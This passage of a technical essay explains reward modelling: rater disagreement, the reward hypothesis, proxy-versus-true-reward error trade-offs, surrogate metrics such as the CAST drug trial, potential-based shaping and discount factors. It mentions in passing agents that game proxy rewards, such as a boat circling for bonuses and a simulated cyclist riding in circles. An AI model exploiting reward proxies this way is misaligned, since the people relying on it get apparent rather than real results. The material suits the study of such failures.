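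More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a learned reward can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They also show that weighted-sum rewards are Pareto optimal in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers evenly. Developers might therefore get further by changing which answers they compare than by using a larger reward model.

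These proofs show that failures can occur, but they don't establish how common they are. Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule that meets both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard model. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that hundreds of raters rarely all agree. The result matters more if the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and avoiding toxic language. An answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

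### How much raters disagree

Measured disagreement depends on which answers the raters see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers were designed to express different values, such as secular or traditional ones. In every country, people's choices spread widely across these values.

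Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers almost always expressed secular values and emphasised individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Four answers sampled from a model usually included none that expressed traditional values, so a rater who wanted such an answer couldn't show that preference by choosing among them. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Low disagreement in a dataset may therefore only reflect how similar the answers shown to raters were.

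Some large datasets can't show disagreement over individual answers. PRISM was designed to capture diverse views and has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, but only one person rated each conversation. Community Alignment, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, analyses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the experts' verdict still differed from the crowdworkers' 23.6% of the time, and the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The 9.2% figure is rough, since the rate of opposite winners across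 the whole dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for settling split votes.

Experts and crowdworkers disagreed about individual answers, but their differences mostly cancelled out in the averages, and both groups ranked the six language models in the dataset identically. Jha still estimates an 86% chance that switching between the two groups would move at least one model in a ranking of ten. Because reward models train on labels for individual answers, Jha suspects that the disagreement affects them more than it affects rankings, but did not test this.

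People can disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different values, and the two can look the same in pooled labels. At the first school, 55% of pupils always choose A and 45% always choose B. If all pupils at a second school had the same opinion but chose carelessly, each picking A 55% of the time, its pooled labels would look the same. The developers could tell the schools apart by asking each pupil the same question again some weeks later. Pupils at the first school would all repeat their answer, while those at the second would repeat theirs only 50.5% of the time.

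Checking labels more carefully helps to separate labelling errors from differences in taste. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without language-model tools matched verified labels on 81% of objective items and 76% of subjective ones. A process that combined a language model, human guidance and retrieved examples reached 93% and 84%, so some of the original disagreement was probably error. The larger remaining disagreement on subjective items may reflect taste, although the verified labels for matters of taste are also opinions.

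*RE-PO* (2025) treats disagreement as error and estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is. This raised a small Llama model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automatic judge, from 36.7 to 41.1. Treating disagreement as error makes sense if the outlying raters are careless, but a rater who consistently applies unusual values can also look unreliable, and a higher benchmark score doesn't show which kind of rater lost influence. Automatic judges also aren't neutral between groups of people. All three language models that Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

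Outsiders often can't check whose opinions a commercial reward model reflects. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

### Whether there is a single objective to find

The discussion so far has assumed that each person's objective can at least be written as a number. The claim that every goal can be written as a reward to maximise is known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that, on their formal reading of the claim, a goal can be written this way exactly when preferences between courses of events, including gambles between them, meet five conditions:

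- **Completeness:** any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse their order.
- **Continuity:** for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
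- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

A group can fail these conditions even if each of its members meets them. Each of the three groups had a consistent ranking, but their majority preferences formed a cycle, so no reward can reproduce them. A parent who finds confidence and mathematical skill impossible to compare also fails one of the conditions, completeness.

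A goal with a limit can violate independence. Suppose the school wants the highest average mark as long as average stress, on a ten-point scale, stays at 6 or below. Plan X gives a mark of 60 with stress of 4, and plan Y gives 80 with stress of 8. The school prefers X, because Y exceeds the limit. Now suppose the school must choose between two coin tosses, one between X and Z and the other between Y and Z, where plan Z gives a mark of 50 with stress of 2. The gamble with X averages a mark of 55 and stress of 3, and the gamble with Y averages 65 and 5. Both gambles keep average stress within the limit, so the school now prefers the one with Y. No single reward for marks and stress produces both preferences. If the developers instead subtract two marks for every point of stress, they change the school's goal.

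Other critics accept that preferences may be measurable but deny that they are the right standard. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes what people ask for from what they prefer, what is in their interest and what is morally right. He argues for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that a system should follow standards suited to its social role and agreed among the people it affects. Under this approach, the tutor's developers would ask raters which explanation a good teacher would give instead of which one they like. People would still disagree about good teaching, but a pupil who finds B slightly tedious might agree that a good teacher would choose it.

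Some alignment researchers deny that even one person has a unique set of true values. Working out what someone values means deciding which moments count, how to resolve contradictions and how to extend old preferences to new situations. A pupil may want to stop revising at four o'clock but wish in June that he had continued. On this view, no fact determines which wish is the real one, so Goodhart's law has to be restated as a comparison between several reasonable interpretations of what he wants, rather than between a proxy and his true values. Optimisation then goes wrong when it leads to situations where interpretations that used to agree conflict, or when the system resolves the conflict in a way he would object to.

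Values can be hard to infer and still have a good description. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, for example, limits what an observer can learn about them from behaviour alone. The usual warnings about proxies apply even if there are no true values, because optimising a proxy is hardly safer when there is no correct answer to compare it with.

Many tasks also have a goal that people agree on and can check. They can check whether a proof is valid, and they can agree that the boat that circled to collect bonus items failed to finish its race. For these tasks, developers can ignore the dispute over true values, although they may still be unable to observe the agreed goal during training. Agreement often covers only part of a job. People can agree on whether a pupil has solved an equation but disagree about how much of the lesson the tutor should spend on the slowest pupils.

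### Ways to proceed

The easiest step is to name the standard against which bias is measured. Readers can check the claim that "the reward model favours short answers more than pupils' average ratings do", but not the claim that "the reward model is biased", because it names no standard. Jha recommends reporting which group supplied the labels and keeping each annotator's labels separate, which lets anyone who prefers a different standard recalculate the bias.

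Developers can also model groups separately. A tutor that gave A to the 55% and B to the 45% would achieve an average usefulness of 1.0, compared with 0.89 if it gave everyone B. But the tutor would have to work out which group each pupil belongs to. If it guesses correctly with probability q in both groups, the average is 0.44 + 0.56q, which exceeds 0.89 only if q is above about 0.8.

When nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, a reward model can estimate a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its estimated range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness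 fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Using the low end is still a choice about whose objective counts, because it in effect gives extra weight to whoever likes an answer least.

Separate models don't help if one decision has to apply to everybody, such as the school's limit on stress. Public deliberation may help, because people can explain their reasons before they vote. Pupils who mildly prefer A may give it up once they learn that other pupils can't follow it. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Somebody still has to choose the participants and a voting rule, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too.

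Developers can also publish their principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised during 2025, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. Critics can dispute these orderings because they are public. But publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that the trained reward follows it, as Hollender and Kraiczy's results show. The tutor's developers could test this by collecting pairs of explanations in which all their principles favour the same one, and counting how often the reward model scores the other one higher.

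## Comparing the noise of the true reward with the bias of a proxy

Once the school has chosen the yearly mark as its standard, the developers can calculate how many yearly marks they need for a better guide than thousands of biased quiz scores.

### Adding up the two errors

For an average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ² and the same bias b, the two kinds of error add up to

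mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Taking more measurements reduces only the second term. When the developers compare two lesson plans with n pupils on each, both averages vary by chance, so the second term becomes 2σ²/n. With the standard deviation of 15 marks used earlier, this term is 450/n.

Suppose there are so many quiz scores that their noise is negligible. If the quiz overstates the benefit of drill by half a mark, its squared error is 0.25, and the yearly test is more accurate once 450/n falls below that, which takes more than 1,800 pupils per plan. If the quiz overstates the benefit by 5 marks, its squared error is 25, and the yearly test is more accurate with more than 18 pupils per plan.

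The same formula applies to training. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm estimates each adjustment from K runs of the policy. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that when the rewards are biased, the average squared error of this estimate is

V/K + ‖∇B‖²

V is the variance of an estimate from a single run. B is the expected total bias over a run, and ∇B measures how fast B changes with the policy. Suppose V is 400 for the true reward and 100 for the proxy, and ‖∇B‖² is 0.25. With 100 runs, the error is 4 for the true reward and 1.25 for the proxy. With 10,000 runs, the errors are 0.04 and 0.26. They are equal at 1,200 runs. This comparison may favour the proxy because it covers only one adjustment to the policy. Training makes thousands of adjustments, and noise partly cancels between them while a steady bias does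 not.

Timor and colleagues also ask how to spend a fixed budget on labels that are noisy but right on average. A developer can buy accurate labels for fewer runs or cheaper, noisier labels for more runs. If labelling one run costs c and leaves noise with variance σ²(c), the budget pays for a number of runs proportional to 1/c. The extra variance in the gradient is then at most proportional to c × σ²(c), so the best price minimises this product.

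| How the noise variance depends on the price c | What to buy |
|---|---|
| Falls faster than 1/c (as 1/cᵖ with p above 1) | The most accurate labels |
| Falls exactly as 1/c | Any, since the product is constant |
| Falls more slowly than 1/c (p below 1) | The cheapest labels |
| Falls in a straight line to zero at some finite price | Either extreme; a middling price is worst |
| Falls as 1/c towards a floor that money can't remove | The cheapest labels |

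Averaging independent raters belongs in the second row, because twice as many raters cost twice as much and halve the variance. Labelling more runs also reduces the scatter that would remain with perfect labels, so one rater per run is usually better than two if runs are nearly free. If each run takes a term of real lessons, the runs can cost more than the labels, which makes accurate labels more attractive. None of this reduces a bias that the raters share, which goes into ∇B.

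### A break-even example

Developers often need to know only which option is better, so they can count wrong decisions instead of measuring squared error. Suppose they face a long series of decisions, each between two options whose true rewards differ by 0.1. Each measurement of the true reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. They also have a proxy that has almost no noise but ranks the two options wrongly in one decision out of ten.

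With n measurements of each option, the measured difference has mean 0.1 and standard deviation √(2/n). For n = 50 the standard deviation is 0.2, so the true difference is half a standard deviation above zero. A normally distributed estimate falls more than half a standard deviation below its mean 31% of the time, so the developers choose the worse option in 31% of decisions. With the proxy, they choose it in only 10%. Each wrong choice reduces the true reward by 0.1, so the average regret is 0.031 with the true reward and 0.010 with the proxy.

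For the true reward to err as rarely as the proxy, the difference must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero. That requires n = 2 × (1.28/0.1)², or about 330 measurements per option.

| Measurements per option | Wrong decisions, true reward | Wrong decisions, proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 50 | 31% | 10% |
| 100 | 24% | 10% |
| 200 | 16% | 10% |
| 330 | 10% | 10% |
| 500 | 5.7% | 10% |
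| 1,000 | 1.3% | 10% |

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the options differ by only 0.05 and the proxy still errs one time in ten, the break-even point rises to about 1,300 measurements. If the options differ by the original amount but the proxy errs one time in five, it falls to about 140. The example also assumes that the decisions are not selected for high proxy scores. An optimiser that searches for high proxy scores will encounter wrongly ranked cases more often than one time in ten.

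The developers can combine the two estimates in a weighted average, with each weight inversely proportional to that estimate's mean squared error. Suppose the proxy's errors are normally distributed across decisions and average zero. If it ranks one pair in ten wrongly, its error in the difference between the options has a standard deviation of about 0.078. With 50 measurements per option, the true reward gets 13% of the weight, and wrong decisions fall from the proxy's 10% to about 8%. With 330, the weights are equal and about 3.5% of decisions are wrong.

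In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) calculates such weights for tests of product changes at Netflix, where the goal was to increase plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the 50 variants had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. The best blend put all of its weight on clicks below about 2 million users per group, 52% at 5 million and about 10% at 25 million. If Netflix could use only one measure, clicks were still the better choice at 25 million.

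As the tests grew larger in Chou's simulations, a rule that used only the proxy approved more changes that did nothing for the true outcome. Such a change may still have a real effect on the proxy, which a larger test is more likely to detect.

### Biases that don't affect the choice

A constant bias, such as ten extra marks for every pupil, does no harm in training either. B is then the same for every policy, so ∇B is zero and the gradient is right on average. The exception is when the policy can influence how many rewards it receives. For example, an extra point for each lesson rewards a tutor for prolonging the course.

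Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless in principle. Other changes that keep outcomes in the same order are safe if the system picks outcomes directly, because the best outcome still gets the highest reward. When outcomes are uncertain, these changes can lead the system to the wrong choice, as with the two rewards that ranked three outcomes identically but ranked a coin toss differently.

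A third kind of harmless bias can speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of adding rewards that encourage progress. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. When the system moves from situation s to situation s′, potential-based shaping adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole course of events, the additions come to

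[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term after it, leaving only −Φ(s₀). That term depends on the starting state, which the policy can't change, so the best policy stays the same.

The tutor's developers could use a prediction of the pupil's yearly mark as the potential, which would give the tutor a signal after each lesson without waiting a year. Suppose γ is 0.99. If one lesson raises the prediction from 60 to 62, the tutor earns 0.99 × 62 − 60 = 1.38. If the pupil has forgotten the material by the next lesson and the prediction drops back to 60, the tutor earns 0.99 × 60 − 62 = −2.6. After discounting, the two lessons together are worth −1.19, the same as if the prediction had stayed at 60, so the tutor gains nothing by teaching material that the pupil soon forgets.

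A plain bonus for progress lacks this protection. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures to shaping rewards that didn't have the potential-based form. In one, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it, and learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the analysis to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

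The potential can be a poor prediction without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains this by showing that, for learners that keep a running estimate of each action's return, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting from different estimates. A good potential therefore starts the learner closer to the correct estimates, while a bad one introduces errors that more experience corrects. The guarantee concerns the best policy, so a learner that stops early may still have some of these errors. If the course has an end, every possible ending also needs the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise the potential left over at the end acts as an extra final reward.

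### Measuring bias and noise

Suppose 25 pupils on each plan have taken both the quiz and the yearly test, and the gap between a pupil's two marks has a standard deviation of 6.7. The average gap on drill minus the average gap on mixed review estimates the quiz's bias towards drill, with a standard error of about 1.9 marks. An audit of this size would detect a 5-mark bias but could not distinguish a half-mark bias from none. The same pupils' yearly marks can also be used to estimate σ, the other number in the break-even formula.

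Chance makes the measured bias differ from zero even when the quiz is unbiased. On average, the square of the measured bias exceeds the square of the real bias by 1.9², or about 3.6, so the developers should subtract this amount from the squared measured bias before comparing the result with the noise. Counting disagreements has a similar problem. In the break-even example with 50 measurements per option, the proxy is wrong in 10% of decisions, but it would disagree with the measured true reward in about 35% of them, mostly because the measured true reward picked the wrong option.

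Internet companies have a lot of practice at this because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. Most of these last a few weeks, but the companies care about whether people still use the product months later, so they often rely on a surrogate, a short-term outcome that stands in for the long-term one. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They fit the prediction to people whose long-term outcomes are already known, apply it to everyone in the new experiment, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the average effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

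The extra precision depends on strong assumptions. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones, and the relation between them must be causal and carry over to the new experiment. For example, drill that raises quiz scores without improving understanding breaks the relation. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, also points out that people with plenty of free time use a product more both this week and next year, even if this week's use has no effect on next year's. The summary also warns that the confidence interval around a surrogate estimate covers noise but not this kind of bias, so it can look reassuringly narrow.

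A company with many past experiments can check directly how well a change's effect on the proxy predicted its effect on the true outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance)

Here ρ is the correlation, across experiments, between the real effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The signal variance is how much the real effects on the proxy vary between experiments, and the noise variance is the chance error within one experiment. Suppose metric A has a ρ of 0.6 and a noise variance a quarter of its signal variance, while metric B has a ρ of 0.9 and a noise variance three times its signal variance. A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.45, so A is the better proxy. In an experiment with ten times as many users, the noise variance is a tenth as large,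 and A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.79.

Estimating ρ from the raw results usually makes a proxy look too good. If the treated group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both the proxy and the long-term outcome go up, and the two appear related even if the treatment did nothing. In a synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the real effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the correlation between the measured effects, calculated from their figures, is 0.53. They remove the shared noise with a statistical model of both the real effects and the measurement noise. Sigerson and colleagues list a simpler remedy, which is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the true outcome in the other. The two halves share the real effect but not the chance errors.

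Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 past experiments on a recommendation system. Their best blend of three metrics had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. Their formula for sign errors implies that a proxy with a quality of 0.30 gets the direction of an effect wrong about 40% of the time, although this figure includes many changes whose effects are too small to matter.

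Proxies do much better on changes with clear effects. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) compared 70 metrics and found that the more readily a metric responded to changes, the less closely it tended to follow the long-term outcome. They searched for blends in which neither property could be improved without worsening the other. When a change had a significant long-term effect on daily use, their chosen blend detected it in the short term 72% of the time, compared with 40% for daily use. In over 500 later experiments, the blend never pointed significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term effect, and they put the rate of such reversals in other analyses at below 1%. They still advise companies to try larger or longer experiments before adopting a proxy.

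A proxy can agree with the long-term result in most experiments and still miss many changes worth adopting. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments, and the conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. However, they report recall of 79% and 65% for changes that Netflix would have adopted based on the 63-day results, which means the predictions missed 21% and 35% of them.

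Most of the experts at the workshop thought changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. The exceptions were mainly changes to pricing, aggressive attempts to raise revenue, and changes in the quality of what users see. For one group of users, Facebook weakened the parts of its ranking formula that demoted low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Companies also stop experiments that look bad early, so they seldom learn whether those experiments would have turned out well.

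### A surrogate that pointed the wrong way

Medicine provides a well-known case of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo.

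In 1991 the investigators reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Judged by the surrogate, the treatment had worked in practically every patient, and measuring more heartbeats would only have confirmed this. Deaths are a much noisier outcome, but with a difference this large, a trial with 100 patients in each group would have recorded more deaths on the drugs than on the placebo about nine times in ten.

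Extra beats did predict death among untreated patients, but the drugs could also provoke fatal heart rhythms, an effect that the count of extra beats did not capture. This violates the assumption that a treatment acts only through the surrogate. A company testing its hundredth small adjustment to a ranking formula has some reason to expect the old relation between surrogate and outcome to hold, but a developer with a new kind of treatment or policy has much less.

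### Correcting the proxy with a few true labels

If the developers have both scores for some pupils, they can use the quiz and remove most of its bias. They average the quiz scores of all pupils on a plan, then add the average amount by which yearly marks exceeded quiz scores among the pupils with both scores. Averaging many quiz scores leaves little noise, so the error comes mainly from estimating the gap between yearly marks and quiz scores.

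Suppose quiz scores and yearly marks have the same variance σ² and a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the gap is

σ² + σ² − 2 × 0.9σ² = 0.2σ²

With 100 paired labels, the corrected average has a variance of 0.2σ²/100, or σ²/500, so it is about as precise as an average of 500 yearly marks. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, the typical error falls from 1.5 marks to about 0.67.

The advantage depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.5, the gap varies as much as the yearly marks do, so the corrected estimate is no more precise than the average of the 100 yearly marks alone. Below 0.5, the correction makes the estimate worse. The developers can avoid this by giving the quiz less weight, multiplying its scores by the correlation before making the correction. The estimate from 100 pairs is then as precise as one from about 526 true labels at a correlation of 0.9, or 133 at 0.5. They also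 have to estimate the correction for each plan separately, because one correction for the whole school would shift both plans equally and leave drill ahead.

A correction estimated from paired labels measures the proxy's bias under the policy that produced those labels. Suppose the quiz overstates yearly marks by 5 after drill and is accurate after mixed review, and the tutor uses drill for three pupils in ten. An audit finds an average overstatement of 1.5 marks, and the developers subtract it. If training on the quiz then leads the tutor to use drill for nine pupils in ten, the average overstatement rises to 4.5 marks, and the old correction leaves 3 marks uncorrected. Separate corrections for drill and mixed review would still be accurate after this change. They would fail if the tutor began to write drill exercises that resembled the next morning's quiz, because the quiz might then overstate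 yearly marks by 15 instead of 5.

Sigerson and colleagues report an example from a workshop participant. In past experiments, activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60. If a team then tries to raise the day-7 figure by sending users a notification every seven days, the prediction no longer holds, because the new activity has a different cause.

The error can also grow when the policy it distorts generates the next round of data. Li, Luo and colleagues call this reinforcement bias in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (2021), and illustrate it with a delivery company that sets bonuses for its riders. In a simplified version of their model, the true reward from a bonus of strength a is a − a²/2, which is highest at a = 1. Stronger bonuses lead riders to press customers for good ratings, so the measured reward exceeds the true one by a²/2.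 The manager estimates how effective bonuses are and sets the next bonus equal to the estimate. Data collected under a bonus of a give an estimate of 1 + 0.5a, so a manager who starts at the ideal bonus of 1 raises it to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, where the true reward is zero.

A single audit doesn't stop this. Suppose the manager checks the data while the bonus is 0.4, correctly finds that the estimate is 0.2 too high, and subtracts 0.2 from every later estimate. The next bonus is 1, which is correct. But at a bonus of 1 the estimate is 0.5 too high, and the manager still subtracts only 0.2. The manager therefore raises the bonus to 1.3, then 1.45, and settles near 1.6, where the company gets only 64% of the best true reward. Li and colleagues correct the estimates with instrumental variables. These are sources of variation in the decision that are unrelated to the measurement error,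 and a company has to find or create one.

Otherwise the developers need new paired labels whenever the policy changes substantially. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months and keep some users on the old version of the product to check the combined effect of all the changes they chose using the proxy. The tutor's developers could do the same, but their labels take a year to arrive, and by then they may have updated the tutor many times.

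## Training on a shorter horizon or an altered reward when data are scarce

The tutor's developers train on quiz scores because yearly marks arrive too late. But developers who have the true reward sometimes train on a different one, because with little data or computing power the correct objective can lead to a worse policy. The clearest example is training with a lower discount factor than the one used to judge the finished policy, which gives less weight to later rewards that the school or company cares about.

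### How a shorter horizon can help

Suppose, for this example only, that the school's true reward is the mark on a good test after every lesson, with a discount factor of 0.99. Compared with drill, mixed review lowers the next mark by 2, raises each of the following four by 1, and then has no further effect. After discounting, review is better by about 1.9 marks. The developers don't know this, so they estimate the difference between the plans at each of the next 100 lessons, each time with a chance error whose standard deviation is 0.5.

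| Discount factor in training | Discounted advantage of review | Chance error | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.06 | 0.58 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 1.90 | 3.30 | 28% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the developers add up 100 estimates, 95 of which contain only noise. With 0.9, those 95 estimates count for much less, so the developers choose wrongly less often, even though the discount factor is wrong. With 0.5, the total also loses most of the real benefit of review, so they nearly always choose drill.

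Without noise, every discount factor above about 0.74 would favour review. In any problem with finitely many situations and actions, the best policy is the same for every discount factor above some threshold. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. A developer can shorten the horizon without biasing the choice of policy, provided the discount factor stays above this threshold.

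A plan that loses 3 marks now and gains 10 marks after 30 lessons is worth about 4.4 marks with a discount factor of 0.99, but −2.6 with 0.9. Training with 0.9 will therefore produce a policy that avoids the plan, however many pupils the developers observe. The best discount factor tends to rise as data accumulate, because more data reduce noise but not the error from discounting later rewards too heavily.

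A shorter horizon also requires rewards that arrive often, so it would not work if the yearly test were the tutor's only reward.

### The planning-horizon bound

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give the standard analysis. Their agent estimates from data how its actions change its situation, then follows the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. The planning loss is the true return that this policy gives up compared with the best policy, in whichever starting situation the gap is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

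R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here γₑ is the discount factor used for evaluation and γ is the one used for planning. R is the largest possible reward per step, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ when the rewards are known but the effects of actions on the situation are not.

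The first term bounds the loss from using the shorter horizon. It simplifies to R times the difference between 1/(1 − γₑ) and 1/(1 − γ), which are the two horizons in steps. With γₑ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so the first term is 90 if R is 1. The return can't exceed 100, so this term alone allows a loss of 90% of the maximum return. It is large because it includes all the reward that could arrive beyond the shorter horizon, even if ignoring that reward doesn't change the policy. In the drill and review example, planning at 0.9 leads to the same choice as planning at 0.99 when there is no noise, so the actual loss is zero.

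The second term is the loss due to limited data. Quadrupling the observations halves it, and cutting the horizon from 100 steps to 10 divides it by at least 100. A shorter horizon also reduces Π. At a discount factor of zero, the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens next can't affect its choice, and only one policy can be optimal unless there are ties. With 10 situations and 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and Jiang and colleagues prove that at least 256 of them can be optimal once the discount factor is high enough.

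They attribute overfitting at long horizons, where the agent fits its plan to chance patterns in the data, to this growing set of policies. In the formula, however, the size of the set matters much less than the horizon, because the size appears only inside a logarithm. At 95% confidence, going from one possible policy to all 1,024 raises the second term by only about 43%.

The table gives the whole bound for 10 situations and 2 actions, with R at 1, 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted.

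| Planning discount factor | First term | Total, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.97 | 66.7 | 124.6 | 72.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 521.8 | 52.2 |

The bound correctly implies that the best horizon gets longer as data increase, but it is too loose for a developer to use to choose a horizon. Even with 10,000 observations of every action in every situation, the best guarantee it gives here is a loss of at most 95 out of a possible 100. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the bound for similar problems and found that it favours the full horizon only above 900,000 samples.

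Lefebvre and Durand derive a bound that is more specific to the problem. Its bias term depends on how much the choice of action changes what happens next, and falls to zero if actions do not affect later situations. A website that shows each advertisement to a new visitor can therefore plan only one step ahead without adding bias. Their bound is tighter than the older one only when the agent's model is accurate enough, and calculating it requires knowing the true environment. They offer it as a guide to which problems suit short horizons.

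### How the best horizon moved with the data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 situations and 2 actions, always using a discount factor of 0.99 for evaluation. For each problem they generated datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each consisting of 10 random actions, and then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best discount factor for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the number of runs. A discount factor of 0.65 corresponds to a horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 for the evaluation. The losses they plot are no larger than about 5, far below what the bound allows.

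These problems suit short horizons unusually well. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen situations, so after a few steps an early choice has little influence on where the agent is. A three-step horizon would do worse for teaching a school subject in which each topic depends on the last. The experiment is good evidence that the best horizon grows with the amount of data, but it is a poor guide to how long the horizon should be in other problems.

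Limited computing power can have the same effect as limited data. Jiang and colleagues also gave a planner an accurate simulator of a game in which a robot explores a map for valuable rocks. They limited the planner to 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs before each decision. At every limit, it did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and the best number of steps increased with the number of runs.

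Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment on random problems and found the same U-shaped curves, with high losses at very short and very long horizons. When they instead kept the discount factor fixed and made the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random, the curves were almost a mirror image of the first set. Under this assumption, the planner is less able to rely on one precise prediction that may be wrong. The best amount of assumed randomness fell as the data increased.

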